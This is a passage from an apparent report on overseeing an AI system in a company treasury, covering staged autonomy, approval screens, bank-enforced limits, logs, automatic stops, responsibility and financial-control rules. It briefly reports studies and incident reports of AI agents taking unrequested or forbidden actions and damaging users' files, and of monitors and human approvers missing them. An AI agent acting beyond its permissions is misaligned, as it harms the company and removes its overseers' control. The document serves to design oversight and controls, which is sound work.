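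The entry for credit lines is the most debatable, since Kyriba would never allow an agent to draw on one. But a needless €2 million loan costs Maas only about €2,300 a week, far less than missing payday might. Review is still worthwhile when the treasurer is at her desk. If 5% of drawings are mistakes and she catches 60% of them, she prevents an average loss of €69 per drawing for perhaps €20 of her time. Authority to act alone matters when she is ill and nobody answers before the bank's cut-off.

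Banning the system from borrowing alone makes more sense if drawing on a credit line could breach a loan condition or worry the bank. In J.P. Morgan's scenario, the system recommends drawing on a credit line, but the CFO hesitates because the forecast seems to rest on old assumptions, and refers the question to the weekly risk committee. A system that has authority to borrow should lose that authority on any morning when the forecast fails its data checks.

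The system could reasonably have a little more autonomy over hedges. If Maas's policy is to hedge exactly half of every confirmed order, an agent has nothing to decide, and ordinary code could place the smaller hedges, subject to a daily limit. Kikis expects something like this eventually. The treasurer would then approve the rule instead of each trade.

The system can still do the preparation under all of these restrictions. KPMG describes agents that carry out preparatory or rule-based tasks by themselves, and this is useful in every row, including new debt. CFOs also seem more comfortable letting AI advise than letting it act. In PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*, 52% of CFOs would take an autonomous system's advice on liquidity or on when to pay, but less than a third would let it shift money between budgets.

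### Widening authority after evidence

Even transfers between a company's own accounts should require human approval at first. The Singapore Consensus advises companies to relax approval requirements only as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Kyriba and J.P. Morgan both support this gradual approach but disagree about how much autonomy agents should eventually have.

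Maas can turn that principle into numbers by writing down, before it starts, what evidence each step requires. For own-account transfers, using the same inputs as before, the steps might be:

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend transfers | A completed trial run and a pass in every stress scenario |
| 2 | Carry out transfers after a person approves them | 240 transfers without a mistake |
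| 3 | Act alone where a mistake would cost up to €2,000 | 2,400 transfers without a mistake |
| 4 | Act alone where a mistake would cost up to €20,000 | None; this is the highest stage |

An action that could lose ten times as much money requires ten times as much evidence. At 20 transfers a day, moving from stage 3 to stage 4 takes about six months. Maas should count the system's stage 2 proposals as they were before anyone corrected them, because otherwise it would be measuring the reviewers' work.

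A system that gets 0.5% of transfers wrong has only about a 30% chance of making 240 in a row correctly. If one transfer goes wrong, Maas doesn't have to start again, but needs about 380 transfers in total to support the same conclusion. The same system would almost certainly never reach stage 4, nor should it, because at that size its mistakes would cost more than the reviews.

Good results with transfers don't justify letting the system hedge on its own. Both may use the same forecast, but a hedge depends on predicted sales six months away, and successful transfers don't test those predictions.

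A fixed timetable can't replace this evidence. EY, which sells treasury consulting, proposes an 18-month roadmap that sensibly has agents advise before they act alone. But 18 months is about 375 working days, and a record of that length without a breach can't rule out a rate of two breaches a year. EY also suggests measuring how far the company reduces its liquidity buffer. This is a fair measure of the benefit, but a smaller buffer doesn't show that the system is safe, and it leaves the company with less liquidity to absorb a mistake.

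### Withdrawing authority after failure

Once a system acts alone, Maas stops learning about mistakes from reviewers, so someone has to keep checking a sample. If 4 of a month's 400 transfers are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, she has nearly a one in three chance of finding none of them. Most mistakes in own-account transfers will show up in the bank balances anyway. For actions whose mistakes wouldn't show up there, the sample needs to be larger.

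Maas then needs to decide how many errors should send the system back to stage 2. It approved the transfers on the assumption that 0.5% would go wrong, or two in an average month of 400 transfers, so withdrawing authority after any error would be too strict. At that rate, six or more errors would happen by chance in only about 2% of months, so six in a month would be a sensible trigger.

If the system breaks a limit, sends money to an unknown account or acts on balances that failed a check, it should go back to stage 2 the same day, without waiting for the monthly count. These failures are serious even if they cost nothing, because a payment that the bank happened to reject is as much a warning as one that went through.

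The withdrawal of permission should cover every action the fault could affect. If the system made a bad transfer because it read yesterday's balances as today's, it can't be trusted with deposits or loans either until someone fixes the feed. If it misread one bank's holiday calendar, Maas may only need to suspend transfers through that bank. The system should also return to stage 2 whenever it gets a new version of the model, and stay there until that version has passed the old scenarios and a replay of past days.

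Before the system regains its authority, someone has to find the cause of the problem, correct it and test the correction, even if a month has passed without further problems. The count of successful transfers then starts again from zero.

All of this assumes that Maas's staff can take the work back. If the system has made every transfer for two years, the one person who knew the bank's cut-off times may have left. Staff could make the transfers by hand for a few days each quarter, starting well before the system first fails.

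## Setting up approvals, limits and stopping rules

Maas's board wants people to approve supplier payments, hedges and new debt, but this protects the company only if the approvers notice bad recommendations. In a survey reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said that AI errors had reached their board or people outside the company, so some mistakes get past whoever checks the work.

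### How often people catch a system's mistakes

The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether reviewers are held accountable for the result.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The task resembles checking a payment file against invoices. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

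| Planted error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| A mistyped number | 82% |
| The right number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions printed on the screen | 31% |

A clerk at Maas would probably notice an €81,000 invoice that appears as €18,000, but she would be much less likely to notice a hedge on an order that doesn't meet the policy's definition of "confirmed".

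A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it. But all the participants were online workers with no stake in the figures, so a treasurer checking her own company's cash might do better.

Professionals don't always do well either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 bank and personnel staff choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some had help from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them so. Others had help from one that ignored both. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice 55% of the time, whichever AI gave it. That isn't much evidence of blind trust, since someone who ignored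 the AI would still agree with it about half the time when choosing between two applicants. It is more worrying that the warning about the biased AI made no difference to how often participants followed it.

Reviewers may also catch some kinds of AI mistake less often than others. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed a wrong grade labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. They corrected lenient grades about equally often under either label, but corrected harsh grades less often when they were labelled as the AI's. Younger and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. If treasurers behave similarly, they may too readily approve recommendations that look prudent, such as the maximum hedge that left Corvo over-hedged by $10 million.

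Finance managers show some of the same deference. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers whose companies already used AI accepted a figure closer to the auditor's when the audit evidence came from an AI than when it came from a person.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing work similar to their real jobs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of debt-collection cases and found that AI help raised accuracy on one check of the debt's balance from 86% to about 95%. Reviewers showed only a small tendency to follow the AI when it was wrong. AI help can therefore make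 a reviewer more accurate overall while she still misses many of the AI's own mistakes, which an approval step is meant to catch.

Better approval screens seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each use one of four screens to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but broke an earlier instruction. For example, the agent might ask to send raw invoices to an approved auditor, although the user had said to send only totals.

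| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The extra gain from assembling that information could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, though they had good reason to be suspicious because half of all the requests were bad.

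### When changing a forecast helps

A person reviewing a forecast can accept it, reject it or change the number. The best evidence on whether to change it comes from companies that forecast demand for their products.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could change the software's forecasts. The planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to help, but small ones often did harm. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, probably because the planners were optimistic. An earlier working paper on these companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that the food company changed 92% of its forecasts,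 while the retailer changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another.

Later studies found less benefit from planners' changes. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) re-analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically helped for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of facts the software lacked. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI forecasts at a European retailer and found that planners did not improve accuracy on average. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, they changed about 5% of the forecasts, and half of those changes helped. They often corrected for weather or discounts that the AI had already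 included, a mistake similar to counting a receipt twice.

People can also judge AI too harshly. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and studied about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to a forecast error when it came from an AI than when it came from an older model, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. This may be because planners soon see how wrong a forecast was, while the people checking emissions figures or grades never found out.

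Cash is not the same as product demand, but the pattern is plausible for treasuries. Here are three changes that Brenner's treasurer makes to the model's Friday forecasts, in millions of euros:

| Her reason | Model | Treasurer | Actual | Model's error | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of shops phoned to say it will pay late | 12 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| "Looks a bit low" | 10 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
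| Lots of snow, so shops should pay early | 11 | 13 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Her changes cut the total error from 5.6 to 3.9, but making only the first one would have cut it to 1.6. This example fits McKinley and colleagues' advice that people should step in only when they know about a special event that the system has no information about.

Brenner could therefore ignore changes below €0.5 million and ask her to name the event behind any larger one. It should also record each change and compare it with the original forecast afterwards, as *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recommends. The record alone may not change her habits. The 2006 paper describes an older experiment in which people kept making harmful changes even though the screen showed that the changes were losing them money.

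Planners can make fewer changes to forecasts without losing much accuracy. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reports that a method requiring minimal involvement from planners performs about as well as traditional methods and takes 38% less time.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* provides the strongest evidence for letting people intervene. In its field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, letting merchants override forecast inputs raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The merchants changed what went into the inventory system, not the order it produced. Brenner's treasurer could do something similar by moving the late payment to next week instead of subtracting €4 million from the total. The system would then also include the money in its forecast for next week, and anyone could see what she had changed.

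### Two hundred recommendations a day

Suppose Maas grows and its system makes 200 recommendations a day, of which 1%, or two, are bad. A reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

- bad ones flagged: 2 × 60% = 1.2
- good ones flagged: 198 × 5% = 9.9

The reviewer raises about 11 flags a day, and about one of them is right. At two minutes each, her 200 daily reviews take six hours and 40 minutes, not counting the time to investigate the flags. She still misses 0.8 bad recommendations a day, or about 200 a year.

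More suspicious reviewers don't solve this. Volunteers using the best of Hossain and colleagues' screens refused 76% of bad requests and 14% of good ones. At those rates, Maas's reviewer would catch 1.5 bad recommendations a day and block 28 good ones, so only one refusal in twenty would be right. She would probably also become less careful over time, since nearly everything she reads is fine. ICAEW's *AI and ethics* cites work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggesting that people put in less effort as the AI they supervise gets better.

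Some people who get too many approval requests approve everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging computer files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what would happen.

Maas would do better to send its reviewer fewer decisions. Suppose that ordinary code picks out the 20 riskiest recommendations, such as those involving large amounts or new counterparties, and that these include 80% of the bad ones. She spends 15 minutes on each and catches 85% of the bad ones she sees.

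| | Two minutes on all 200 | Fifteen minutes on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations she sees | 2 | 1.6 |
| Bad ones caught | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Good ones wrongly flagged | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 60% |
| Time | 6 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours |

If the 20 recommendations the code selects include less than about 71% of the bad ones, Maas catches fewer than she would by glancing at all 200. She can check this share by running the selection on last year's known mistakes. Approving supplier payments in batches also reduces the number of reviews.

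### Designing an approval

Suppose the system recommends borrowing €4 million, and the decision is important enough for a proper review. The approval request first shows Maas's treasurer the balances and expected payments, but not the recommendation. She enters her own figure, €2 million, and only then sees the €4 million, which gives her a specific difference to investigate.

Committing to a figure first doesn't seem to stop people from using good advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice and could then revise. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones. Participants moved about 40% of the way towards the advice, and the share was similar for AI and human advisers. An adjustment of that size would put Maas's treasurer at about €2.8 million, a compromise that isn't necessarily right. She should find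 out why the two figures differ before anyone borrows money.

The screen should therefore show the exact action, the relevant policy limit and the source of each important number. It should also show the alternatives, including doing nothing, and what each would cost. Maas should test any new screen on planted mistakes before trusting it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

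Refusing should take no more work than approving. When Beck and colleagues required people to type in the right number after marking one as wrong, people marked fewer as wrong. Accuracy didn't fall, because they also objected to fewer correct numbers. At Maas, though, a missed mistake usually costs far more than a needless question. If refusing a loan means filling in a form while approving it takes one click, tired staff will approve it. Maas should ask for a one-line reason in both cases. The reason should be something that can be checked later, such as "the hotel chain confirmed by phone that it will pay next week", rather than just "Agreed".

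The treasurer also needs to be able to refuse a request in practice. If refusing at 2.45 p.m. means missing the bank's 3 p.m. cut-off and paying wages late, she will approve it. Requests have to reach her early enough for her to arrange an alternative, and her manager shouldn't judge her by how many she approves.

A long run of approvals can be a warning sign. If 1% of recommendations are bad and she catches 60% of them, the chance that she refuses none of 500 is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. If she does refuse none, either the system is better than Maas thought or she has stopped checking. Planted errors can show which. Maas should score them by type, since she could catch 60% overall but only 31% of the mistakes that require knowing the policy. The software must also remove every planted error before anything goes to the bank, whether or not she catches it. The tests should be repeated, because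 people's behaviour changes over time. Darapaneni and colleagues mention judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits.

### Limits that work without the approver

Some protections shouldn't depend on anyone paying attention. An experiment shows how a limit differs from a requirement to ask first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

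People with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve each action. The group with standing rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they usually said yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Some may have liked what the agent suggested, and no company money was involved. But an "ask" rule has the same weaknesses as any other approval, so Maas needs some "never" rules.

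Those rules are best set at the bank. If Maas's treasury software enforces a €100,000 limit, a single fault in that software could both cause a wrong payment and keep the limit from blocking it. A limit set at the bank applies to every instruction, whichever program or person sent it.

Limits per payment and per day are useful, but they don't cap the total paid out over several days. Suppose Maas normally pays out €9 million a week and paid out €3 million on its busiest day last year. A daily limit of €3.5 million would still allow €17.5 million over five days, more than all the cash in the company's accounts. Maas therefore also needs a cumulative limit of perhaps €11 million a week. Each bank sees only its own accounts, so Maas has to divide that total among its banks or have separate software add up the payments across them.

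The bank should also hold a list of approved beneficiaries, the accounts that may receive Maas's money. The system then can't pay an account that isn't on the list, though it can still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount.

Each person and program needs its own credentials, so that no single login can both propose and release a payment to a supplier:

| Login | What it can do | What the bank refuses |
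|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Draft supplier payments; move limited amounts between Maas's own accounts | Releasing a payment to anyone else; adding a beneficiary |
| The clerk | Request a new beneficiary | Approving her own request |
| The treasurer | Release a batch of supplier payments; approve a beneficiary | Releasing a batch that has changed since she reviewed it |
| The CFO | Raise a limit for one day, with a second person | Raising it alone |

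Kyriba adds that configuring an agent's task is close to creating a payment instruction, so whoever does it shouldn't be the only one approving what the agent recommends. If the treasurer set up the supplier run, her deputy should release it.

Automatic blocks can do much better than people, at least in a test. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions, forbidden results fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for the one agent they tested. But the software had to predict each action's consequences, and it missed about one violation in nine. A bank that refuses every payment above €100,000 has a much easier job, because it only has to compare two numbers.

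### A forged change of bank details

Maas must pay Lindqvist, a timber supplier, €180,000 on Friday. On Monday, a criminal posing as Lindqvist's accounts office emails Maas. The email quotes the right invoice number and asks Maas to use a new bank account from now on.

The AI system detects that the sender's address differs by one letter from the usual one. That warning is useful, but Maas shouldn't rely on it, because the next forgery might come from Lindqvist's real mailbox. The more important protection is that the system's login can't change a supplier's bank details and can only pass the request to a clerk.

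The clerk phones Lindqvist on the number in its original contract, not the one in the email. Lindqvist says it hasn't changed banks. The clerk refuses the request and warns the treasurer. On Friday, Maas pays Lindqvist's existing account as usual.

Now suppose the clerk is busy and rings the number in the email. The criminal answers and confirms everything. The treasurer still has to approve the new account, but if she sees only "confirmed by phone", she'll probably approve it, and her approval will give almost no protection against the clerk's mistake. She has a good chance of spotting the problem if the form shows the number the clerk dialled beside the number on file. Ordinary code could also block the request until the two numbers match.

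If she approves it anyway, the payment might still be stopped, because some banks check whether the payee's name matches the account. Maas also has the bank wait two working days before paying any new beneficiary, and sends a notice of the change to Lindqvist's old contact details. If someone at Lindqvist reads the notice by Wednesday, the payment can still be stopped before the money reaches the criminal.

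If all of that fails, the bank still won't send more than €10,000 to a new beneficiary in its first ten days. Maas sends €10,000 on Friday and rings the number on file to ask whether it has arrived. Lindqvist says no, and the treasurer asks the bank to try to recall the payment. Maas may lose €10,000 instead of €180,000. To guard against several forgeries in the same week, Maas can also cap total payments to new beneficiaries at, say, €30,000.

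These precautions take little time. If Maas has 400 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year, the clerk makes 20 calls. At half an hour for each change, that is ten hours a year. The drawback is that honest suppliers with large invoices have to wait for most of their money. The CFO and a second person can lift the cap early, but only after someone has called the number on file.

### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

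If the criminal does get €10,000, Maas needs to know who dialled which number, who approved the account and what each of them saw at the time. Kyriba recommends a record that links the data the system used, its reasoning, its recommendation, the approval and the action that followed. The reasoning is probably the least reliable part of that record, as o3's miscalculated probability showed, so the log should also store the inputs and a result calculated by ordinary code.

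The log should include refusals, blocked payments and failed attempts as well as completed actions. Neither the AI system nor the people who use it should be able to edit or delete entries. Numbering the entries consecutively makes a missing one easy to spot.

Someone also has to use the approval record. Every morning, software at Maas can match each payment on the bank statement to an approval with the same account, amount and date. A payment with no matching approval is an emergency. If an approved payment doesn't appear on the statement, the bank may only have missed a cut-off, but someone should check before sending the payment again.

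### Automatic stops and working by hand

A reviewer who finds a problem on Tuesday afternoon can't undo what the system did that morning. Maas therefore needs software, separate from the AI system, that blocks new actions as soon as something serious happens:

- a payment on the bank statement has no approval
- the bank balances are out of date
- the log stops recording
- payments reach the daily limit
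- cash falls below the board's floor.

Each trigger can go off for harmless reasons. If each of the five does so on 1% of days, independently of the others, at least one goes off on about 5% of days, or 12 times a year. That may be tolerable if a person can clear a false alarm in ten minutes, but not if the company loses a day each time. Maas can replay last year's data to see how often each trigger would have gone off, then adjust the triggers. A second person should agree before anyone restarts the system.

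An AI agent should generally need less approval to stop a payment than to make one, but Kyriba's sample limits require escalation before an agent suspends a suspicious payment. That makes sense for wages and taxes, where a mistaken delay could do real harm. Delaying an ordinary supplier payment for a few hours does little harm, so the agent could reasonably suspend it without approval and then notify the treasurer.

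The treasurer also needs a way to stop the system if its software has crashed or won't respond. The simplest way is for each bank to disable the system's login when she or her deputy phones. They should try this once with every bank, on a quiet day, and time it. Disabling the login doesn't cancel instructions that the bank has already accepted, so she needs to ask which payments are still waiting and whether the bank can stop them.

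People then have to make the payments themselves. Suppose 60 are due that day, and each takes one person four minutes to enter and a second person two minutes to check and release. Working in parallel, they need just over four hours, so they have to start before 11 a.m. to meet a 3 p.m. cut-off. If the system stops at noon, they can make only about 45 payments, so Maas should decide in advance which ones go first. Wages and taxes are obvious choices, followed by suppliers who would stop delivering if they weren't paid.

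When the system stops, staff need a recent list of payments, working bank logins for at least two people, and phone numbers for the banks and main suppliers, all kept outside that system. Staff who already make transfers by hand for a few days each quarter can use one of those days for a full rehearsal, including the call to the bank.

Before they enter the first payment, they need to compare the list with what each bank has already received. The system may have sent 20 of the 60 payments before it stopped, and without this check Maas would pay those suppliers twice.

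## Assigning responsibility for the decisions

If one of Maas's 60 payments never goes out, people may mean different things when they ask who was responsible. The clerk who skipped the payment was responsible for making it. The treasurer is accountable for the mistake inside the company, so she has to explain it to the CFO and may lose her bonus. Maas itself is legally liable, so the supplier can sue the company for the money but normally can't sue the clerk or the treasurer.

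An AI system can do the task, but a company cannot discipline it, and no major legal system treats it as a person that can owe money. Accountability and liability therefore stay with people and companies, however much of the work the software does.

### Who decides, who knows and who can stop it

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends a named owner for each tool, with both the authority to change it and accountability for the results. It also recommends a chart of responsibilities for things like prompts and data sources. At Ferncliff, a chart for the whole treasury might look like this:

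| Role | Decides | Must know | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Which action classes the system may take alone, and the cash floor | The worst loss each permission allows, and any serious failure | All autonomous action |
| CFO | Limits within the board's policy, and who owns the system | Test results, open faults and loan conditions | Any action class, the same day |
| Treasurer | Daily borrowing, investing and hedging | The forecast range, the debts due and the accounts they leave from | Any recommendation, and the system's bank login |
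| System owner | Settings, model version and retesting | What has changed and how often the system is wrong | The software, or an update to it |
| Data owner | Which record is the correct one | Who changes the data and which systems use it | A faulty data feed |
| Approver | Yes or no to one action | The exact action, its sources and the alternatives | That action |
| Internal audit | What to examine | Anything it asks for, including the logs | Nothing directly; it reports to the board's audit committee |
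| Software supplier | The product's design and when to update it | Known faults, and which customers they affect | The service, or a faulty update |
| Bank | Whether an instruction passes the agreed checks | Who may give instructions, and up to what amount | A payment that breaks those limits |

With only three or four people in its treasury, Ferncliff will have to combine some of these roles. Most combinations are fine, but COSO advises separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output. If the treasurer approves deposits, her deputy or someone in IT should own the system.

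Data owner is probably the easiest role to leave empty, because the people who change treasury's data often work outside treasury. Ferncliff's sales department agrees payment terms with customers and may not know that a cash forecast depends on them. COSO gives the example of a finance team whose cash flow model used terms from an outdated customer contract, which distorted its liquidity projections. The team fixed this by taking terms only from a current, vetted store of contracts, but that works only if someone has the job of keeping the store current.

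Internal audit has no power to stop a payment, because an auditor who could veto daily decisions would later have to audit her own decisions.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to the ethnography site EPIC's summary of her work, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when the whole system fails.

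A treasury can easily create one. If Maas gives its reviewer two minutes for each of 200 recommendations a day and holds her accountable for every bad one she approves, its process will lead her to approve about 200 bad ones a year even if she does exactly what it asked. More time wouldn't be enough if her screen left out facts she needed, or if she had no practical way to reject a recommendation. In each case, she would be blamed because she signed the approval, and the people who designed the process would be protected, although they had more control over the outcome.

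Elish's idea is open to reasonable objections. She studied famous accidents, which can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Blame in the press also differs from legal liability, which in a treasury usually falls on the company. Sometimes the operator is at fault. A treasurer who has 15 minutes and all the invoices but approves a hedge in nine seconds can't fairly blame the software.

Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a learning system's mistake is so remote from anyone's choices that nobody deserves the blame. This seems avoidable in a company, because someone chose to give the system its permissions and someone else could have revoked them.

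Before Maas names a reviewer, it can look at a few past mistakes and ask what she would have had to do to prevent each one. If the role wouldn't give her the time, on-screen information or authority to do that, Maas should either provide what is missing or make someone else accountable for that kind of mistake.

### Financial control rules

Few companies are subject to a law written specifically for AI in treasury. General rules on company controls matter more, and which ones apply depends mostly on where a company lists its shares.

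If Ferncliff's shares trade in New York, it must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the CFO to certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the audit committee about any significant weaknesses. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the external auditor must generally also give an opinion on those controls.

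Both sections deal with whether the accounts are reliable rather than whether decisions are wise. If Ferncliff's system borrows $5 million that the company doesn't need, and the accounts show the loan correctly, Ferncliff has wasted some money on interest but may not have a control problem under the act. If the system pays a large sum to a criminal and nobody notices for months, Ferncliff probably does have a control problem, because these controls should also catch unauthorised uses of the company's assets. The CFO can't excuse a false certificate by saying that software prepared the figures.

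Neither section explains how to document a control that uses AI. COSO suggests asking whether management relies on the AI's output as evidence that the control works. Suppose Ferncliff's system matches accounting entries to bank records. If a clerk approves the matches after looking only at the system's output, management is relying on it, and Ferncliff should keep the prompt, the settings, the model version and enough evidence to show that the control worked. If the clerk repeats the matching herself for a sample, COSO doesn't count this as reliance, and Ferncliff can keep less evidence.

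COSO is a private body, and KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's formally issued frameworks from supporting guidance such as its AI guidance. Ferncliff wouldn't break any rule by ignoring the AI guidance. But most US-listed companies use COSO's main framework for their section 404 assessments, so an auditor may well ask about the AI guidance too.

Companies with a main share listing in London follow the UK Corporate Governance Code. Provision 29 covers "material controls", which include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so it could cover a payment limit or a rule on who may change the AI system's permissions. The Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that writes the code, says in its *Provision 29 Mythbuster* that the board should review these controls at least once a year. The annual report should then declare whether they were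 effective on the balance sheet date and describe any that weren't.

The new declaration applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to the Chartered IIA's *UK Corporate Governance Code Provision 29*, so companies whose financial year is the calendar year will make their first one in 2027. Because the declaration describes controls on a single date, it might not mention a control that failed in June but worked again by December. The code is "comply or explain", so a board can depart from the provision if it gives its reasons, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley is a strict legal requirement.

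The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* states that, in a 2023 sample of 100 companies, 84 reported that they had reviewed their controls, but only 27 covered all the material ones.

### What bank guidance is good for

Articles about AI in treasury often cite the model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011. Regulators replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Neither version applies to a manufacturer. The new guidance isn't enforceable even for banks, although regulators can still act against a bank if poor model management leads it into unsafe practices.

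The guidance also leaves out much of what treasuries are buying. If Ferncliff were a bank, the guidance would cover its forecasting model but not its rule-based nightly sweep or its AI agent. The regulators exclude generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, so separate guidance may follow.

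The most useful practice to borrow is "effective challenge". The people who question a model should understand it, be independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior analyst who can see that the forecast is wrong but is ignored doesn't meet that standard. Ferncliff may have no independent expert on staff, but it could pay one for a few days a year or swap reviewers with another company's treasury.

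The guidance also suggests tighter limits or closer monitoring if a bank has to use a model before anyone has validated it. This would suit a treasurer who has to replace old forecasting software that stops working mid-quarter.

### The EU AI Act

Maas is in the Netherlands, so the EU's AI Act applies to it. The act puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight and record-keeping, on "high-risk" uses. These include certain uses in hiring, education, policing, border control and essential services, as well as safety components in some products. Forecasting a company's own cash, placing its deposits and hedging its currency risk aren't on the high-risk list.

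A treasury could fall under two entries on the high-risk list without expecting to. The first covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons. A tool that scores a hotel chain is outside this entry, but one that decides whether a self-employed decorator may pay in 60 days could be inside it, since a sole trader is a natural person. The second covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If Maas used an AI system to grade its reviewers on planted errors, that system might be high-risk. Ordinary code that counts the errors they caught would probably not qualify.

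For uses of AI outside the high-risk list, Maas has only light duties. As originally passed, the act required companies that use AI to make sure their staff understood the technology well enough. In 2025 the European Commission proposed softening that requirement, so Maas should check the current wording. The act also requires developers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This could matter if Maas builds its own agent to email suppliers about their invoices.

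A treasury system that the act treats as low-risk could still lose all the company's money. The classification is mainly about harm to people's health, safety and rights, so it is a poor guide to how much control a treasury needs over the system.

### When software makes a contract

Suppose Ferncliff's system, acting within its limits, enters into a currency forward with a bank's trading program at 2 a.m., and nobody at either company sees the contract until morning. The contract is almost certainly binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under that act, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. An English court similarly held in 2007 that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued within the insurers' criteria, even if the insurers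 didn't yet know about them.

It is less clear what happens if the system exceeds its limits. When an employee does so, courts apply the law of agency, which covers when one person can legally bind another. US courts had not yet applied those principles to autonomous AI systems as of October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

A company can also bind itself to an agent's contract by ratifying it, which means accepting it after the fact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises this possibility. If Ferncliff discovers a loan that its system had no authority to take and then spends the money, a court may well decide that the company has ratified the loan. The treasurer should immediately object in writing and not spend the money.

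*Quoine v B2C2* is the leading case on a mistaken automated trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017, after Quoine failed to update several of its systems, the exchange ran short of orders and automatically closed some other customers' positions. As a result, those customers bought ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

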